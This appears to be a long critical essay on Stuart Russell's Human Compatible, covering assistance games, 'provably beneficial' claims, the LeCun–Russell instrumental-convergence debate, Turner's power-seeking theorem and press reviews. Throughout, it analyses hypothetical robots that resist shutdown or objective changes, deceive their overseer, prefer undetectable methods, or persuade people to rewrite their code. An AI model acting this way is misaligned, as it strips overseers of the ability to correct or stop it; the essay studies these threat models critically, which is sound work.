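They repeated the comparison with 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences. Their main measure was *regret*, the reward Robbie loses by acting on his estimate of θ instead of its true value. They also measured the error in his estimate in two ways. Teaching beat expert demonstration on all three measures (F above 962, p below 0.0001). Those statistics are strong evidence that the difference is real, but they don't measure how much reward teaching adds. On two of the measures, the advantage was larger with 3 landmarks than with 10, presumably because there is less to teach.

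Robbie didn't know that Harriet was teaching him. He ran a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that the demonstrator is pursuing reward more or less competently. In a further experiment, the researchers varied how competent Robbie assumed Harriet to be. Regret was lowest when he expected her to be good but fallible, and highest at the extremes. He learned nothing from her path if he assumed she moved at random, and if he assumed she was perfect, he found that many different preferences would have led to the same path.

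The tests had no human participants, so the results show that teaching would help if people did it well. The paper advises designers to expect experienced users to teach, which violates the assumption that demonstrations are efficient. Some users already do this with recommender systems. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that he knew people who avoid clicking on things so that the system won't show them more of the same.

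### Codes that both players have to know

The paperclip game has several equilibria, although Russell writes that it has only one. Suppose Harriet makes two *staples* when she wants paperclips, and Robbie understands this. If her *v* is high, she now gets 2(1 − *v*) + 90*v*, which is more than 51 when *v* is above 49/88, or about 0.557. Robbie's best reply to two staples is 90 paperclips, so again neither can gain by changing. They average 68.3, only slightly less than with the natural code.

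They do badly if they use different codes. If Harriet uses the reversed code and Robbie the natural one, he makes 90 staples when she wants paperclips, and their average payoff falls to 23.9, less than half of what they would get if he ignored her.

There is good reason to think the players would settle on the natural code. Russell finds it by starting from what Harriet would do alone and letting each player in turn improve their policy in response to the other's, and real people may reach it in a similar way. But the paper is more careful than the book. Its best pair of policies is the best the players could do if they coordinated perfectly before Harriet learned θ, and the paper calls it "clearly infeasible" to program both players like that. It leaves the question of how two independent players come to understand each other to future work.

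In richer games the difficulty is much greater. Filan pointed out that if Harriet has a keyboard, one equilibrium is for her to type out her whole reward function and leave the rest to Robbie. Even without a keyboard, she could spell it out in binary by moving left and right in a maze. Hadfield-Menell agreed that such codes can carry any amount of information. But if the two sides disagree about the code, Robbie may do arbitrarily badly, and with many codes a small mismatch could have him minimising what she cares about. He said that relying on a code merely replaces the original difficulty with a "preference specification specification problem". Ordinary behaviour conveys less information, but learning from it is much safer because it relies only on people doing roughly what they want, and their small mistakes tend to have small consequences.

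### What "provably beneficial" can mean

Russell's claim that such machines are "provably beneficial" has taken several forms. In his January 2017 slides, he listed as a "desired theorem" that the human is provably better off with the robot, and proposed moving the theory gradually towards reality. In later slides, Russell (2019) put "Theorem: robot is provably beneficial" beside a diagram of the off-switch game. In the book, published that October, he calls the phrase "an aspiration rather than a promise". His Berkeley centre, CHAI (2020), wrote in a progress report that machines built on the three principles are provably beneficial "under some conditions".

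In *If We Succeed*, Russell is more specific about the conditions. He says that a robot solving an assistance game has non-negative value to humans under certain assumptions about the "support and bias" of its prior, where the support is the set of preferences to which the prior gives nonzero probability. He cites the 2016 paper for this result, but it is not among the three theorems in that paper's main text, which are about the coordinator, acting on the average, and teaching.

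Suppose Robbie always has the option of doing nothing, which leaves Harriet exactly where she would be without him and so has a value of zero. If he chooses the policy with the highest expected value to her, that value is at least zero.

The guarantee's weak point is the word "expected", because the expectation is based on Robbie's beliefs. Russell imagines a Harriet who stapled her finger to a table as a child and would pay to have staples taken away. Suppose one person in ten is like this and values a staple at −1, while everyone else values it at 0.5, and Robbie has to decide whether to make 90 staples before he has seen anyone do anything. The expected value is 90 × (0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1) = 31.5, so he makes them. The guarantee holds, even though one person in ten is 90 worse off. Now suppose half of all people hate staples but Robbie still believes it is one in ten. He still makes the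 staples, but the true average is 90 × (0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 1) = −22.5. His reasoning is sound, but because his prior is biased, people would be better off on average without him.

More evidence can correct a bias like that, but not if the true value lies outside the range Robbie considers possible, as in another of Russell's examples. Robbie is certain that a paperclip is worth between 25 and 75 cents to Harriet and that a staple is worth the rest of the dollar, but a paperclip is actually worth 12 cents to her. When he offers her four paperclips for a staple, she rightly refuses, because she would be giving up 88 cents for 48. Robbie thinks she has made a mistake, because the trade would benefit her at every value of *v* he considers possible. The mistake would be smallest if *v* were 25 cents, so that becomes his best guess, and each further refusal makes him more certain of it. If Robbie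 can also trade on her behalf, he will eventually accept the offer she keeps refusing, and she will lose 40 cents each time.

This is why Russell wants the prior to rule nothing out, but he admits this is hard in practice. Harriet might value paperclips at 12 cents on weekdays and 80 at weekends, so no single number would describe her preferences. Or she might care about the colour of the sky, which is not on Robbie's list. Russell wanted a machine that detects when nothing on its list explains her choices and infers that something is missing, but in 2019 he knew of no working example.

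Hadfield-Menell thought missing items of this kind lay behind many failures, both feared and already seen. He said Facebook measured how much people engaged with the site but not how much they regretted it. He also said that most work on assistance games lacked a rigorous account of where the prior should come from. A company with many users could fit one to data. Shah and others at Berkeley had explored another possibility, in which the robot treats the state of the world when it is first switched on as evidence of what people want, since they have already arranged much of it to suit themselves. For example, a vase in the middle of a table suggests that somebody doesn't want it broken.

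The paperclip game is a poor test of the guarantee because nothing in it has a negative value. Russell correctly calls Robbie provably beneficial to Harriet in the game, provided that she plays it correctly, but a Robbie who chose his batch by rolling a die would also never leave her worse off than she would be with no robot. The game does show how the two can communicate.

In chapter 8 of the book, Russell sketched the theorem he would eventually like to have, which is far stronger than a guarantee of non-negative value. It would guarantee, with very high probability, that a machine of a given design behaves in a way very close in value to the best that any machine with the same physical and computing power could achieve. It would also have to hold no matter how intelligent the machine's parts became. He wrote that researchers were "a long way" from proving anything like this for really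 intelligent machines in the real world.

Russell cautions that a theorem about the real world is only as good as its assumptions. He compares his assumption that Harriet is rational to an engineer's assumption that a beam is perfectly rigid. No beam is, but engineers know from experience when the difference matters, and nobody has such experience with superhuman machines. He adds that his assumption is probably much worse than the engineer's, because people are not even close to rational. The results still hold with some randomness in Harriet's behaviour, but he thought it far from clear what happens with the full complexity of real people.

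Even when a proof about a program is correct, its guarantee can fail in the world. Cryptographers have proved digital systems secure, but attackers have then read passwords from the sound of the keyboard, which the proofs did not cover. Similarly, Russell says, engineers might prove that a machine can't rewrite its own code, and the machine might then persuade a person to do it. When a proof fails, he warns against adding an assumption to make it work, such as that the code never changes. Researchers should instead redesign the machine so that it has no incentive to change its code. He accepts assumptions without which "we might as well go home", such as that the universe follows reasonably stable laws and that people care what happens to them.

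Hadfield-Menell claimed less for the mathematics than Russell did. He told Filan in 2021 that building existing systems as solutions to assistance games would not by itself meaningfully reduce the risk of catastrophe, because methods for tracking uncertainty were not good enough for machines powerful enough to be a threat. He valued the games mainly as a tool for analysis. Researchers can work out the best that a person and a robot could do together in a given situation, then examine what uncertainty about the person's preferences would remain. If that uncertainty could matter, the person and the robot need more time together or a better way to communicate before anyone deploys the robot in that situation.

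## Machine-learning researchers who thought the danger easily avoided

On 26 September 2019, twelve days before *Human Compatible* came out, Scientific American published *Don’t Fear the Terminator* by Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University and Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They dismissed the kind of danger the book describes, writing that people overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate.

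Intelligence and the drive to dominate go together in humans, LeCun and Zador argued, because our ancestors were often violent primates who used their intelligence to gain status and mates. But intelligence, like horns, is an adaptation that doesn't by itself make an animal want to fight. Orangutans are among the cleverest animals but live mostly alone, and female Asian elephants cooperate without clear hierarchies. Machines did not evolve, so they have no survival instinct unless someone builds one in. LeCun and Zador did worry about lost jobs, rising inequality and the use of AI in weapons. They thought armies of superintelligent robots might fight World War III, but under human command.

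None of this affects Russell's coffee calculation, in which Robbie the robot disables Harriet only because he can't fetch her coffee if she switches him off. Russell made this point in the comments when LeCun posted the essay on Facebook, and Yoshua Bengio asked LeCun to respond. LeCun was already annoyed because Russell had told *Vanity Fair* that people had explained the problem to him "in very simple terms", which LeCun took as being called stupid. According to the transcript, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun replied that he understood the argument perfectly well. He thought it mattered only in a "fantasy world" where engineers clever enough to build superintelligent machines would be foolish enough to give them objectives with no safeguards.

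### What LeCun expected engineers to do

LeCun gave five reasons for confidence. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to protect itself. Designers would build safeguards into its objective from the start, and would keep the ability to add more. Even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a person who is infinitely more intelligent than it is. And a second machine, built only to neutralise the first, would win if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones.

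The first reason applies to errands, although Harriet may want to switch Robbie off before he gets back. It doesn't help with a machine that runs a power grid, because that job never ends.

Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, was as puzzled as LeCun about why anyone would build a robot able to kill people without also giving it priorities that put a human life above coffee. She accepted that aligning a machine's values with ours was still a research problem, but thought that combining symbolic reasoning with machine learning could bring a solution closer. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute replied that there were too many caveats to write down, and that companies had strong reasons to sell AI before it was safe enough.

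Russell replied to Rossi that people build misaligned machines "all the time". One of his examples was Google's photo-labelling software, which had labelled pictures of Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, as gorillas. Its designers had set it to minimise the total number of errors, as if every error were equally bad.

### A penalty for disabling Harriet

LeCun's safeguard terms solve the coffee problem as Russell stated it. Suppose Robbie's designers deduct 10 for disabling Harriet. Disabling her is then worth 1 − 10 = −9, while leaving her alone is worth 0.99. Robbie would leave her alone even if he were certain she was about to switch him off, because being switched off is worth 0, which is better than −9.

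But the deduction still applies only to harms that someone listed. If Robbie can trick Harriet into thinking he is already back in his cupboard, the trip is worth the full 1, and a machine that maximises its score will trick her to gain the extra 0.01.

Broader penalties can create new problems. LeCun and Zador cited Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to injure a human being "or, through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". Suppose Robbie loses 10 whenever Harriet is disabled, whatever the cause, and there is a 3 percent chance that she will slip on the icy steps on her way to work and be disabled. His expected loss is 0.3 if she goes out, so he has a reason to lock her in.

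The broadest penalty would apply to anything Harriet would object to, including harms that nobody had listed. But Robbie would have to find out what she objects to, which is the problem Russell wants researchers to work on. LeCun came fairly close to this idea when he said that autonomous systems would need a trainable part in their objective so that their handlers could teach them to behave. Bengio also hoped that learned values would handle surprises better than hard rules.

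LeCun compared Russell's scenario to building cars without brakes. Steven Pinker made the same comparison when he debated the book with Russell in June 2020, in the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations*. He said that engineers don't design a car only to go from A to B as fast as possible, but also give it brakes, a steering wheel and a catalytic converter. He thought that a machine pursuing one goal regardless of everything else would be plainly unintelligent, and that nobody would put it in charge of anything.

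Russell called the distinction between one goal and many "a complete red herring". Once designers decide how much each goal counts, the goals combine into a single ranking of possible futures, which is still wrong if something is missing. An objective with a thousand terms would probably lack another million that nobody thought of, and an optimiser tends to push whatever is missing to an extreme if that helps with the terms it has. Pinker answered that the scare stories all involve a single goal, which is true, but Russell's argument doesn't depend on those stories. Brakes are reassuring because engineers know how cars hurt people and because a car doesn't search for ways around them.

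### Correcting mistakes in time

LeCun expected some objectives to be wrong at first, just as early jetliners lost their wings and early cars had no seat belts. He thought engineers needed to be able to change objectives quickly when problems surfaced. Societies already correct people's objectives, since parents teach children how to behave and laws punish people and companies for doing harm. In his view, this should be easier with machines, because engineers can rewrite a machine's objective directly, while laws have to influence people from outside.

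His example was his own employer, which had given up maximising clicks and later dropped time spent in the app as a criterion too. Russell wrote "QED", because a platform that reached billions of people for hours every day had still been running on the wrong objective. (Retelling this to Pinker in 2020, Russell had LeCun say that clicks were "the incorrect objective". In the thread LeCun had said only that when bad side effects emerge, people take measures to correct them.)

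The episode supports both of them. Capable engineers deployed a bad objective around the world, which LeCun had said would take unbelievable stupidity. They also replaced it, as he had said they would, but the algorithm had no way to stop them.

A more capable machine might resist having its objective changed. Suppose Harriet decides that her robot Robbie should water the plants instead of fetching coffee. By Robbie's current objective, this is as bad as being switched off, since either way no coffee arrives. If he would press a button to prevent the switch-off, he would also press it to prevent the change. Russell told Pinker that, in general, an agent whose objectives are going to change can expect to fail at its present ones, and asked why it would go along with the change.

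Late in the thread, LeCun listed points he and Russell might agree on. Nobody can predict all the effects of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives and must do so whenever bad effects appear. There should also be an easy way to train minor parts of an objective through simple interaction. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally producing powerful systems with bad and "(somehow) un-modifiable objectives". The coffee calculation is Russell's explanation of how objectives could become un-modifiable, and LeCun never showed why it would not apply to corrections.

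LeCun's comparison with the law has a similar weakness. He described companies and governments as superhuman entities that societies keep in line, but added that this occasionally fails and that the failures are a more immediate existential threat than AI. He also claimed that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell asked whether anyone had designed climate change, which he blamed on fossil-fuel companies that had outwitted everyone else. Pinker later gave a simpler explanation, that people like energy and nobody has had to pay for the damage. Pinker's explanation doesn't involve a superhuman company, but on either account nobody designed the damage, so Russell's example counts against LeCun's claim.

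LeCun proposed that defensive machines would deal with a rogue machine if safeguards failed. Bengio understood Russell to be saying that armed robots might also have faulty objectives, leaving people worse off. LeCun said he meant something more like police than an army, with authority only over machines. He did not explain why the defenders would have the advantage, and his example of the virus suggests that attacking can be much easier than defending.

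LeCun also suggested that if a machine became clever enough to foil human attempts to set its objective, people could build an equally powerful one to set it. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one program produces output such as pictures and a second, the discriminator, judges whether it looks real. Bengio, who had helped to invent the technique, replied that discriminators tend to be biased. If the discriminator stays fixed while the first program trains against it, the first program ends up making the same kind of picture over and over. It has found whatever the discriminator scores highest, and Russell fears a machine will do much the same with any fixed objective.

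Pinker put more trust in testing, and said that engineers should "test the living daylights" out of a system before giving it control over anything. Russell agreed that they should test, but doubted it would give them much confidence. Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of examples and still missed an arithmetic bug. To test a machine more capable than people, engineers would have to simulate all the ways it could use the world. Pinker replied that the same complexity would limit the machine, which could not predict how people would react or learn about the physical world without slow experiments. That is a reason to doubt that a machine could suddenly become all-powerful, and Russell agreed that some of the imagined powers were nonsense. But a machine without perfect foresight would still be a problem if it could plan better than the people trying to correct it.

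Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, asked researchers in 2016 when superintelligence would arrive. In response, 67.5 percent said in more than 25 years, which Etzioni called beyond the foreseeable horizon. Russell had given that answer himself, but he and the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that the same logic would lead people to ignore climate change.

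By 2020 Etzioni had a better argument. He listed "canaries", milestones that would come before human-level AI: machines that formulate their own learning problems, self-driving cars that match human drivers, AI doctors, and programs that can hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic. When one was reached, he argued, people would have "ample time" to design robust off-switches, which is true only if off-switches are easy to design. Chatbots have since reached the last milestone. A forum user had already pointed out in *Response to Oren Etzioni* that the milestones were supposed to mean that human-level AI was close, which is a bad time to begin a difficult research project. He compared the plan to funding disease control only after an epidemic has started.

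### How likely is the dangerous plan?

Zador doubted that disabling Harriet would be a good plan, because people might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. If pressing the button carries a 0.3 chance that the neighbours will destroy Robbie, it is worth only 0.7, and he does better to leave Harriet alone. If he is so powerful that nobody can retaliate, he has many other ways to stay on, such as putting a force field around the switch. Zador compared Russell's solution to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638.

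Russell replied that he had defined a particular problem and given the correct solution to it. He added that he also wants to avoid a robot that nobody can switch off. Zador seems right that violence would rarely be the best plan for a machine that people could punish. But people can punish only what they notice, so the threat of retaliation gives Robbie a reason to prefer methods that Harriet won't detect.

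Bengio observed that both sides considered the problem of aligning machines with human values unsolved, and he thought it reasonable to expect a solution eventually. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent probability of success while Russell was not, though neither side had given a number. With about 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing everyone amounts to 7.7 million expected deaths. Pinker complained that people can justify any precaution by multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous harm, and gave the example of toxic killer gerbils. That is a fair objection to some arguments about extinction, but people routinely insure against one-in-a-thousand risks.

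Bengio later became more concerned about the danger. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, he warned that people might unwittingly build a dangerous system, because alignment is difficult and competition favours more powerful and autonomous machines.

Russell's forecast was milder than his reputation suggests. He told Pinker that he did not find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, because people would probably get early warnings and then either solve the problem or severely restrict the technology. This is similar to LeCun's view that people correct mistakes as they appear, but Russell thought they would succeed only if researchers worked on the possible failure beforehand.

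Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, was trying to prove a theorem about power-seeking when the thread appeared, and he found the discussion "really, really confused". He thought LeCun and Zador's essay raised one good question, which was why an objective chosen by people must reward seeking power. But nobody in the thread had asked how likely it is that seeking power is the best plan, given a particular environment and beliefs about what objectives the machine might have.

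Turner's theorem, published in 2021 with Rohin Shah and others, addresses that question by counting. Suppose Robbie can either let himself be switched off, which leads to one permanent outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. If Robbie cares only about the final outcome, he chooses the one with the highest reward, so he lets himself be switched off in 6 cases and stays on in 18. A machine that has been switched off has very few options, and the theorem shows that, under most ways of shuffling the rewards, having more options is at least as good as having fewer.

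Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives three reasons why this does not establish that a catastrophe would follow. One is that "power" in the theorem means only being well placed to achieve one's goals, and those goals could be benefiting humanity, drinking green tea or saving the whales. A machine might keep itself switched on to pursue any of these without wanting to disempower anyone.

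In another argument, Thorstad replaces the single switched-off outcome with nine harmless ones in Dreamland, a place Robbie can never leave. These could be counting nine different breeds of sheep. Nine of the twelve outcomes are now in Dreamland, so the highest reward falls there three times out of four. If we can predict what machines will do by counting outcomes, designers can make most machines harmless by adding more harmless outcomes. If we can't, because a sensible machine would regard all the sheep as much the same, then counting outcomes was poor evidence that machines would resist being switched off.

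The last reason is that engineers don't assign rewards by shuffling them among outcomes. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of shuffles that would make him a criminal, but doesn't make him more likely to become one. This argument is convincing, and it leaves Turner's question open, because how likely a machine is to seek power depends on how people train it.

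The objection is weaker against Russell, who never assumed that objectives were random. He thinks people will choose sensible objectives but leave things out. His conclusion follows only if the omissions are serious enough for the machine to gain from taking control. A small error, such as slightly overvaluing green tea, would not make a machine dangerous.

Turner later came to doubt that the reward used in training is the machine's goal, which both Russell and Turner's own theorem assume. He now considers this a misconception, because reward only shapes the habits the machine acquires. LeCun had made a related point in the thread, that AI systems learn by optimising an objective in advance and then carry out the task without regard to it. This was a fair description of most AI in 2019, but he did not claim that it would be true of the autonomous machines he hoped to see, for which he said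 nobody yet had a good design.

### Can goals be separated from common sense?

Within four weeks of the book's publication, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University, wrote an essay for *The New York Times* titled *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*. She rejected the picture, shared by Russell and the other skeptics, of an intelligent machine into which someone puts an objective. She discussed Russell's example of a superintelligent climate-control system that restores carbon dioxide to its old level by reducing the human population to zero. She objected that such a machine is supposed to surpass people in general wisdom and social skills, yet lacks common sense.

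In people, Mitchell argued, intelligence is bound up with emotions, desires and a sense of self, and these can't easily be separated. If anyone ever builds a generally intelligent machine, which she thought would take many decades if not centuries, its goals will develop along with its other qualities as it takes part in human society. Common sense, values and social judgment will temper how it pursues them, because general intelligence cannot exist without these. She even doubted that such a machine would keep a computer's speed. She quoted Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and answered "perhaps not", since people can't use their own neurons to add up a grocery bill. (They can use a calculator, though, and so could the computer.)

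Russell had replied to a version of this argument in chapter 6 of his book, using what Nick Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Russell writes that a self-driving car won't start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 as it becomes a better driver. This example doesn't answer Mitchell's claim, because she accepts that a machine with a narrow skill such as driving can have any goal, but denies that this is true of a machine with general intelligence.

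A better reply would separate knowing what people value from caring about it. A machine that understands society well enough to run its climate policy would know that people don't want to die. Mitchell, like Rodney Brooks, expects such a machine to act on that knowledge. Yet plenty of people with common sense, raised in human society, have knowingly done terrible things to others. A machine that acquired its values in the same way might acquire bad ones that nobody chose.

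Mitchell and Russell agree on more than her essay suggests. She wrote that objectives cannot simply be "inserted", and he had told Rossi that there was no hope of working out the right objective and putting it into a machine. Her criticism therefore applies to the standard model at least as much as to Russell's alternative, in which the machine learns what people want as it goes along. She added the prediction that restraint will come with general intelligence. She wrote that she could not prove this, and in 2019 there were no machines general enough to test it on.

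## What press and scientific reviewers made of the book

Most newspaper critics accepted the book's warning more readily than Mitchell did. Ian Sample, in the *Guardian*, found it convincing and called the book "surely the most important book on AI this year", a line Penguin quotes in its praise for the book. Richard Waters of the *Financial Times* admired its "bracing intellectual rigour" and thought its dry humour kept it accessible to lay readers.

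Russell had reason to be wary of newspapers. Dihal (2020), in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, her review for *Physics Today*, retells a story from the book about a meeting of the World Economic Forum. Someone asked Russell when superintelligent AI might arrive, and he guessed, strictly off the record, that it would be within his children's lifetime. Less than two hours later the *Daily Telegraph* had an article quoting him, complete with pictures of rampaging Terminators. (The paper was kinder in 2019, when it put the book on its Christmas list and called it "an excellent, nuanced history".)

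### How much of the proposal reached readers

Jim Hahn, in *Library Journal*, relayed Russell's warning that uncontrolled AI might bring people into conflict with intelligent machines. He recommended the book to technology enthusiasts but did not mention Russell's proposal for preventing the conflict.

The reviewer for Kirkus, an American trade magazine of book reviews, did better, contrasting machines that optimise fixed objectives with machines that ask permission, do trial runs and accept correction. But the reviewer left out Russell's reason for expecting this behaviour, which is that the machines are unsure what people want. Without that reason, asking permission sounds like one more safeguard for engineers to add, as Yann LeCun had recommended. The verdict was about Russell's warning. The reviewer thought the book made a strong case for planning for the day when machines can outsmart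 us.

John Gilbey, who teaches computer science at Aberystwyth, mentioned the "Principles for Beneficial Machines" in *Times Higher Education* without saying what they were. He called the principles a potential strategy and described Russell's vision as "far from a road map". He expected that building benevolent, morally acceptable and unbiased machines would remain difficult far into the future.

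Matthew Hutson of the *Wall Street Journal* got closer to the difficulties, asking in a passage reprinted by the review aggregator Book Marks how to balance the wants of different people, or of one person at different times, and whether there is even a single self with coherent desires. Applying Russell's first principle requires answers to these questions. The publisher's quotation for the British paperback stops at "a delicious excursion" and omits the words that follow, "into the philosophy of utilitarianism and the psychology of preferences", so readers would not have learned from it that Hutson had raised these questions.

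In March 2020, the technology site The Next Web published the fullest account of the principles in the press. Its reviewer explained all three and why a machine should be unsure of its objective, and noted Russell's worries about conflicting preferences and owners with evil desires. But the reviewer described the result as a system that "would never spin out of control", although Russell himself called provable benefit an aspiration.

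Hahn, Gilbey and the reviewers for Kirkus and The Next Web did not mention the assistance game or ask whether its theorems hold. That is no great failing in a short review for general readers, but it means we can learn very little from their praise about whether Russell's remedy would work. The praise is better evidence that he writes well and made people take the danger seriously.

### David Leslie in *Nature*

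David Leslie, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute in London, wrote the most hostile review. *Nature* published it on 2 October 2019, six days before the book came out, under the headline "Raging robots, hapless humans: the AI dystopia". In the long extracts on Book Marks, Leslie called the book a major stride in AI studies and its discussion of misuse incisive. But he thought the book neglected the good AI was already doing in areas such as disease detection and disaster relief. He mainly criticized Russell's idea of intelligence, which he found "dizzyingly inconsistent".

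Leslie argued that Russell's definition of intelligence reduces it to instrumental rationality, the skill of finding means to a given end. He added that Russell all but admits that intelligence involves more than this skill, and that this makes his definition incoherent.

Russell does define intelligence as acting in a way that is likely to get one what one wants. By this standard, the gut bacterium *E. coli* has a little intelligence, since it swims for longer when it senses that glucose is increasing. A few pages later, Russell writes that wisdom, wit, imagination and creativity may be essential to an intelligent agent, "or they may not". This is consistent with his definition, which sets the standard for success but leaves open which abilities are needed to meet it.

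Leslie's charge has more force if we apply the definition literally. A thermostat set to 20 degrees, which nearly always achieves its objective, would then be more intelligent than Harriet, who would like to cure malaria and probably won't. Russell obviously doesn't believe this. He means success across many difficult tasks, and elsewhere in the book he describes the goal of AI research as a system that anyone could ask to teach a molecular biology class or run a government. But his definition doesn't include that standard. He also writes of machines "more intelligent than us" as if there were a single scale, an idea he later called completely inapplicable to machines. So Leslie is right that the meaning of "intelligence" changes from one part of the book to another.

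I doubt that this weakens Russell's warning much. The coffee calculation requires only a machine that plans better than the people trying to correct it, and it doesn't use the word "intelligence".

Leslie also objected to the examples. Russell imagines a machine that asphyxiates humanity in order to deacidify the oceans, and Leslie struggled to identify any intelligence in it. Mitchell had the same reaction to the climate-control machine. By Russell's definition the machine is intelligent because it achieves its objective. Someone who thinks intelligence includes judging whether an objective is worth the harm it causes will disagree, but the machine is equally deadly under either definition. No definition can settle the more important question of whether a machine capable of such a feat would also have the judgment to refrain. Leslie's complaint is fairer as a criticism of the example's persuasiveness.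 Sceptical readers will stop reading when they have to believe that someone would give a machine control of ocean chemistry with nobody checking its plans.

Leslie was not convinced that a "second intelligent species" would ever arrive, and complained that Russell merely rehearsed more than sixty years of unanswered criticisms and repeated failures. Russell is open about the failures. He recounts that enthusiasm for AI collapsed in the late 1960s, that a report for the British government concluded in 1973 that no part of the field had had the impact its researchers promised, and that after a second collapse his own Berkeley course had 25 students in 1990. (By the time he wrote the book it had more than nine hundred.)

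Russell argues against extrapolating from this record with an example from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard read the report in *The Times* the next morning and thought of the nuclear chain reaction on a walk afterwards. One such story shows only that eminent people can be badly wrong about what is impossible. That is enough to support Russell's claim that it is prudent to prepare, but not a prediction that the machines will come. This part of Leslie's review has aged worst, since programs can now hold the kind of substantive conversation that Oren Etzioni listed as a warning sign.

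Leslie also accused Russell of techno-solutionism, the habit of treating every difficulty as an engineering problem. This objection is vaguer than his previous one, but Russell has less of an answer to it. In Leslie's view, intelligence is part of the human condition and demands "continuous, critical self-reflection". In the assistance game, neither Harriet nor Robbie evaluates whether her preferences are worth having. The game cannot represent Harriet wondering, for example, whether she has chosen the wrong career. Later versions let her discover her tastes by trying things, such as a first cup of tea, but they cannot represent this kind of doubt either. Russell changed whose ends the machine serves but kept the old picture of reasoning, in which somebody supplies the ends and the machine looks for the means.

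The review's best-known claim is that the real control problem is "reining in the triumphalist creators" of autonomous AI, who work under the misguided definition of intelligence "that Russell himself champions". It is unfair to say that Russell champions this definition, because he sets it out to argue that people don't want machines that are intelligent in this sense and that the field's idea of success is wrong.

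A stronger objection is that the three principles describe what a designer should build but don't give anyone the power to enforce them. A company could replace everybody's preferences in the first principle with those of its directors, and the mathematics would work just as well. Russell needs laws and institutions to prevent that, and the book does call for tighter governance. But restraining developers would not solve his technical problem, because even a regulator with complete authority over every laboratory would need to know which designs people could correct or switch off.

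### What reviewers thought was missing

James McConnachie wrote in *The Times* that Russell had sidestepped the biggest problem, consciousness. Russell writes that AI researchers know nothing about consciousness and that no behaviour requires it. McConnachie replied that it might be crucial if machines are to have their own purposes rather than mimic or obey human ones. He found the book's technical parts too difficult and its philosophical parts too easy, and concluded that it was "not quite the popular book that AI urgently needs".

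Russell has a good answer to the narrow question of whether a machine must be conscious to be dangerous. If you worked out from a program's code that it would form and carry out a plan to destroy the human race, learning that running it would also make the machine conscious wouldn't change your prediction, because you based it on the code. McConnachie may be right that only a conscious being has purposes in the full sense, but Robbie doesn't need purposes of that kind to disable Harriet. It is less clear that the same argument works for the machines Russell proposes. A machine that has to learn what people care about may need to understand experiences such as grief or pain, and Russell's thought experiment doesn't show whether it could do that without having any experiences of its own.

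Mark Vernon, a psychotherapist who reviewed the book for the *Church Times*, liked the same passage because he thought it avoided hype. He too doubted the remedy, which he described as programming machines to benefit people while keeping it unclear exactly what this entails. He thought it might be technically possible, but that people would find this uncertainty hard to live with and that anyone rich enough to build AI would probably have clearly specified goals.

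The first of these worries overlooks that the machine, rather than the person, has to be uncertain. Even if Harriet is certain that she wants coffee, and Robbie soon becomes nearly certain of it too, Robbie will still be uncertain about things she never mentioned, such as the neighbour's seedlings. Vernon's remark about the builders is shrewder. A founder with one clear ambition may well prefer a machine without this uncertainty, and nothing in the mathematics gives that founder a reason to choose otherwise.

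Vernon's greater fear was that people who depend on machines will forget what it means to be human. He thought the science behind AI reduces intelligence to decision-making and leaves out the imaginative intelligence of Jane Austen or Bach, and the spiritual intelligence that produced the visions of Hildegard and Dante. Leslie had made a similar complaint. Russell's narrow definition of intelligence suits an argument about machines that outplan people, but it gives him little to say about which human abilities are worth keeping once machines can do the planning. Vernon noticed that Russell says people will need to become good at "the art of life itself" but says little about what that would involve.

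Dihal, who studied stories about AI at Cambridge, liked the book better than Leslie did. She found it more down-to-earth than earlier books on superintelligence by Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark, and thought it one of the clearest explanations of AI's basic concepts. But she misquoted its central idea. She found Russell's definition of intelligence confusing, but the sentence she quoted for it, about machines whose actions "can be expected to achieve our objectives", is his definition of a *beneficial* machine. He defines an intelligent machine as one that achieves *its own* objectives, and he wrote the book because those can differ from ours. If a sympathetic academic reviewer could miss this distinction, many casual readers probably did too.

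Dihal's main objection was that too many people were writing about superintelligence and too few about more pressing problems such as algorithmic injustice, meaning unfair treatment by automated systems already in use. She granted that a few brilliant people should think about the subject, but stressed "a few". She judged superintelligence a much smaller risk to the next generation than catastrophic global warming or a world war, though she gave no figures. Even if her ranking is right, how many people should work on each problem also depends on how many already do and what one more could achieve. In 2020 far more researchers were working on the climate than on how to control superhuman machines.

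### Endorsements, prizes and ordinary readers

Penguin prints praise from, among others, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the astronomer Martin Rees and Elon Musk, who is quoted from a tweet. Several of the endorsers already agreed with Russell, including Tegmark, who had written the 2014 *Huffington Post* article with him. The most informative endorsement is from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on probability and causation, who wrote that the book had made him "a convert" to Russell's concerns. Kahneman and Tegmark praised the solution as well as the warning, but readers can't tell from a jacket quote how closely either man had checked it.

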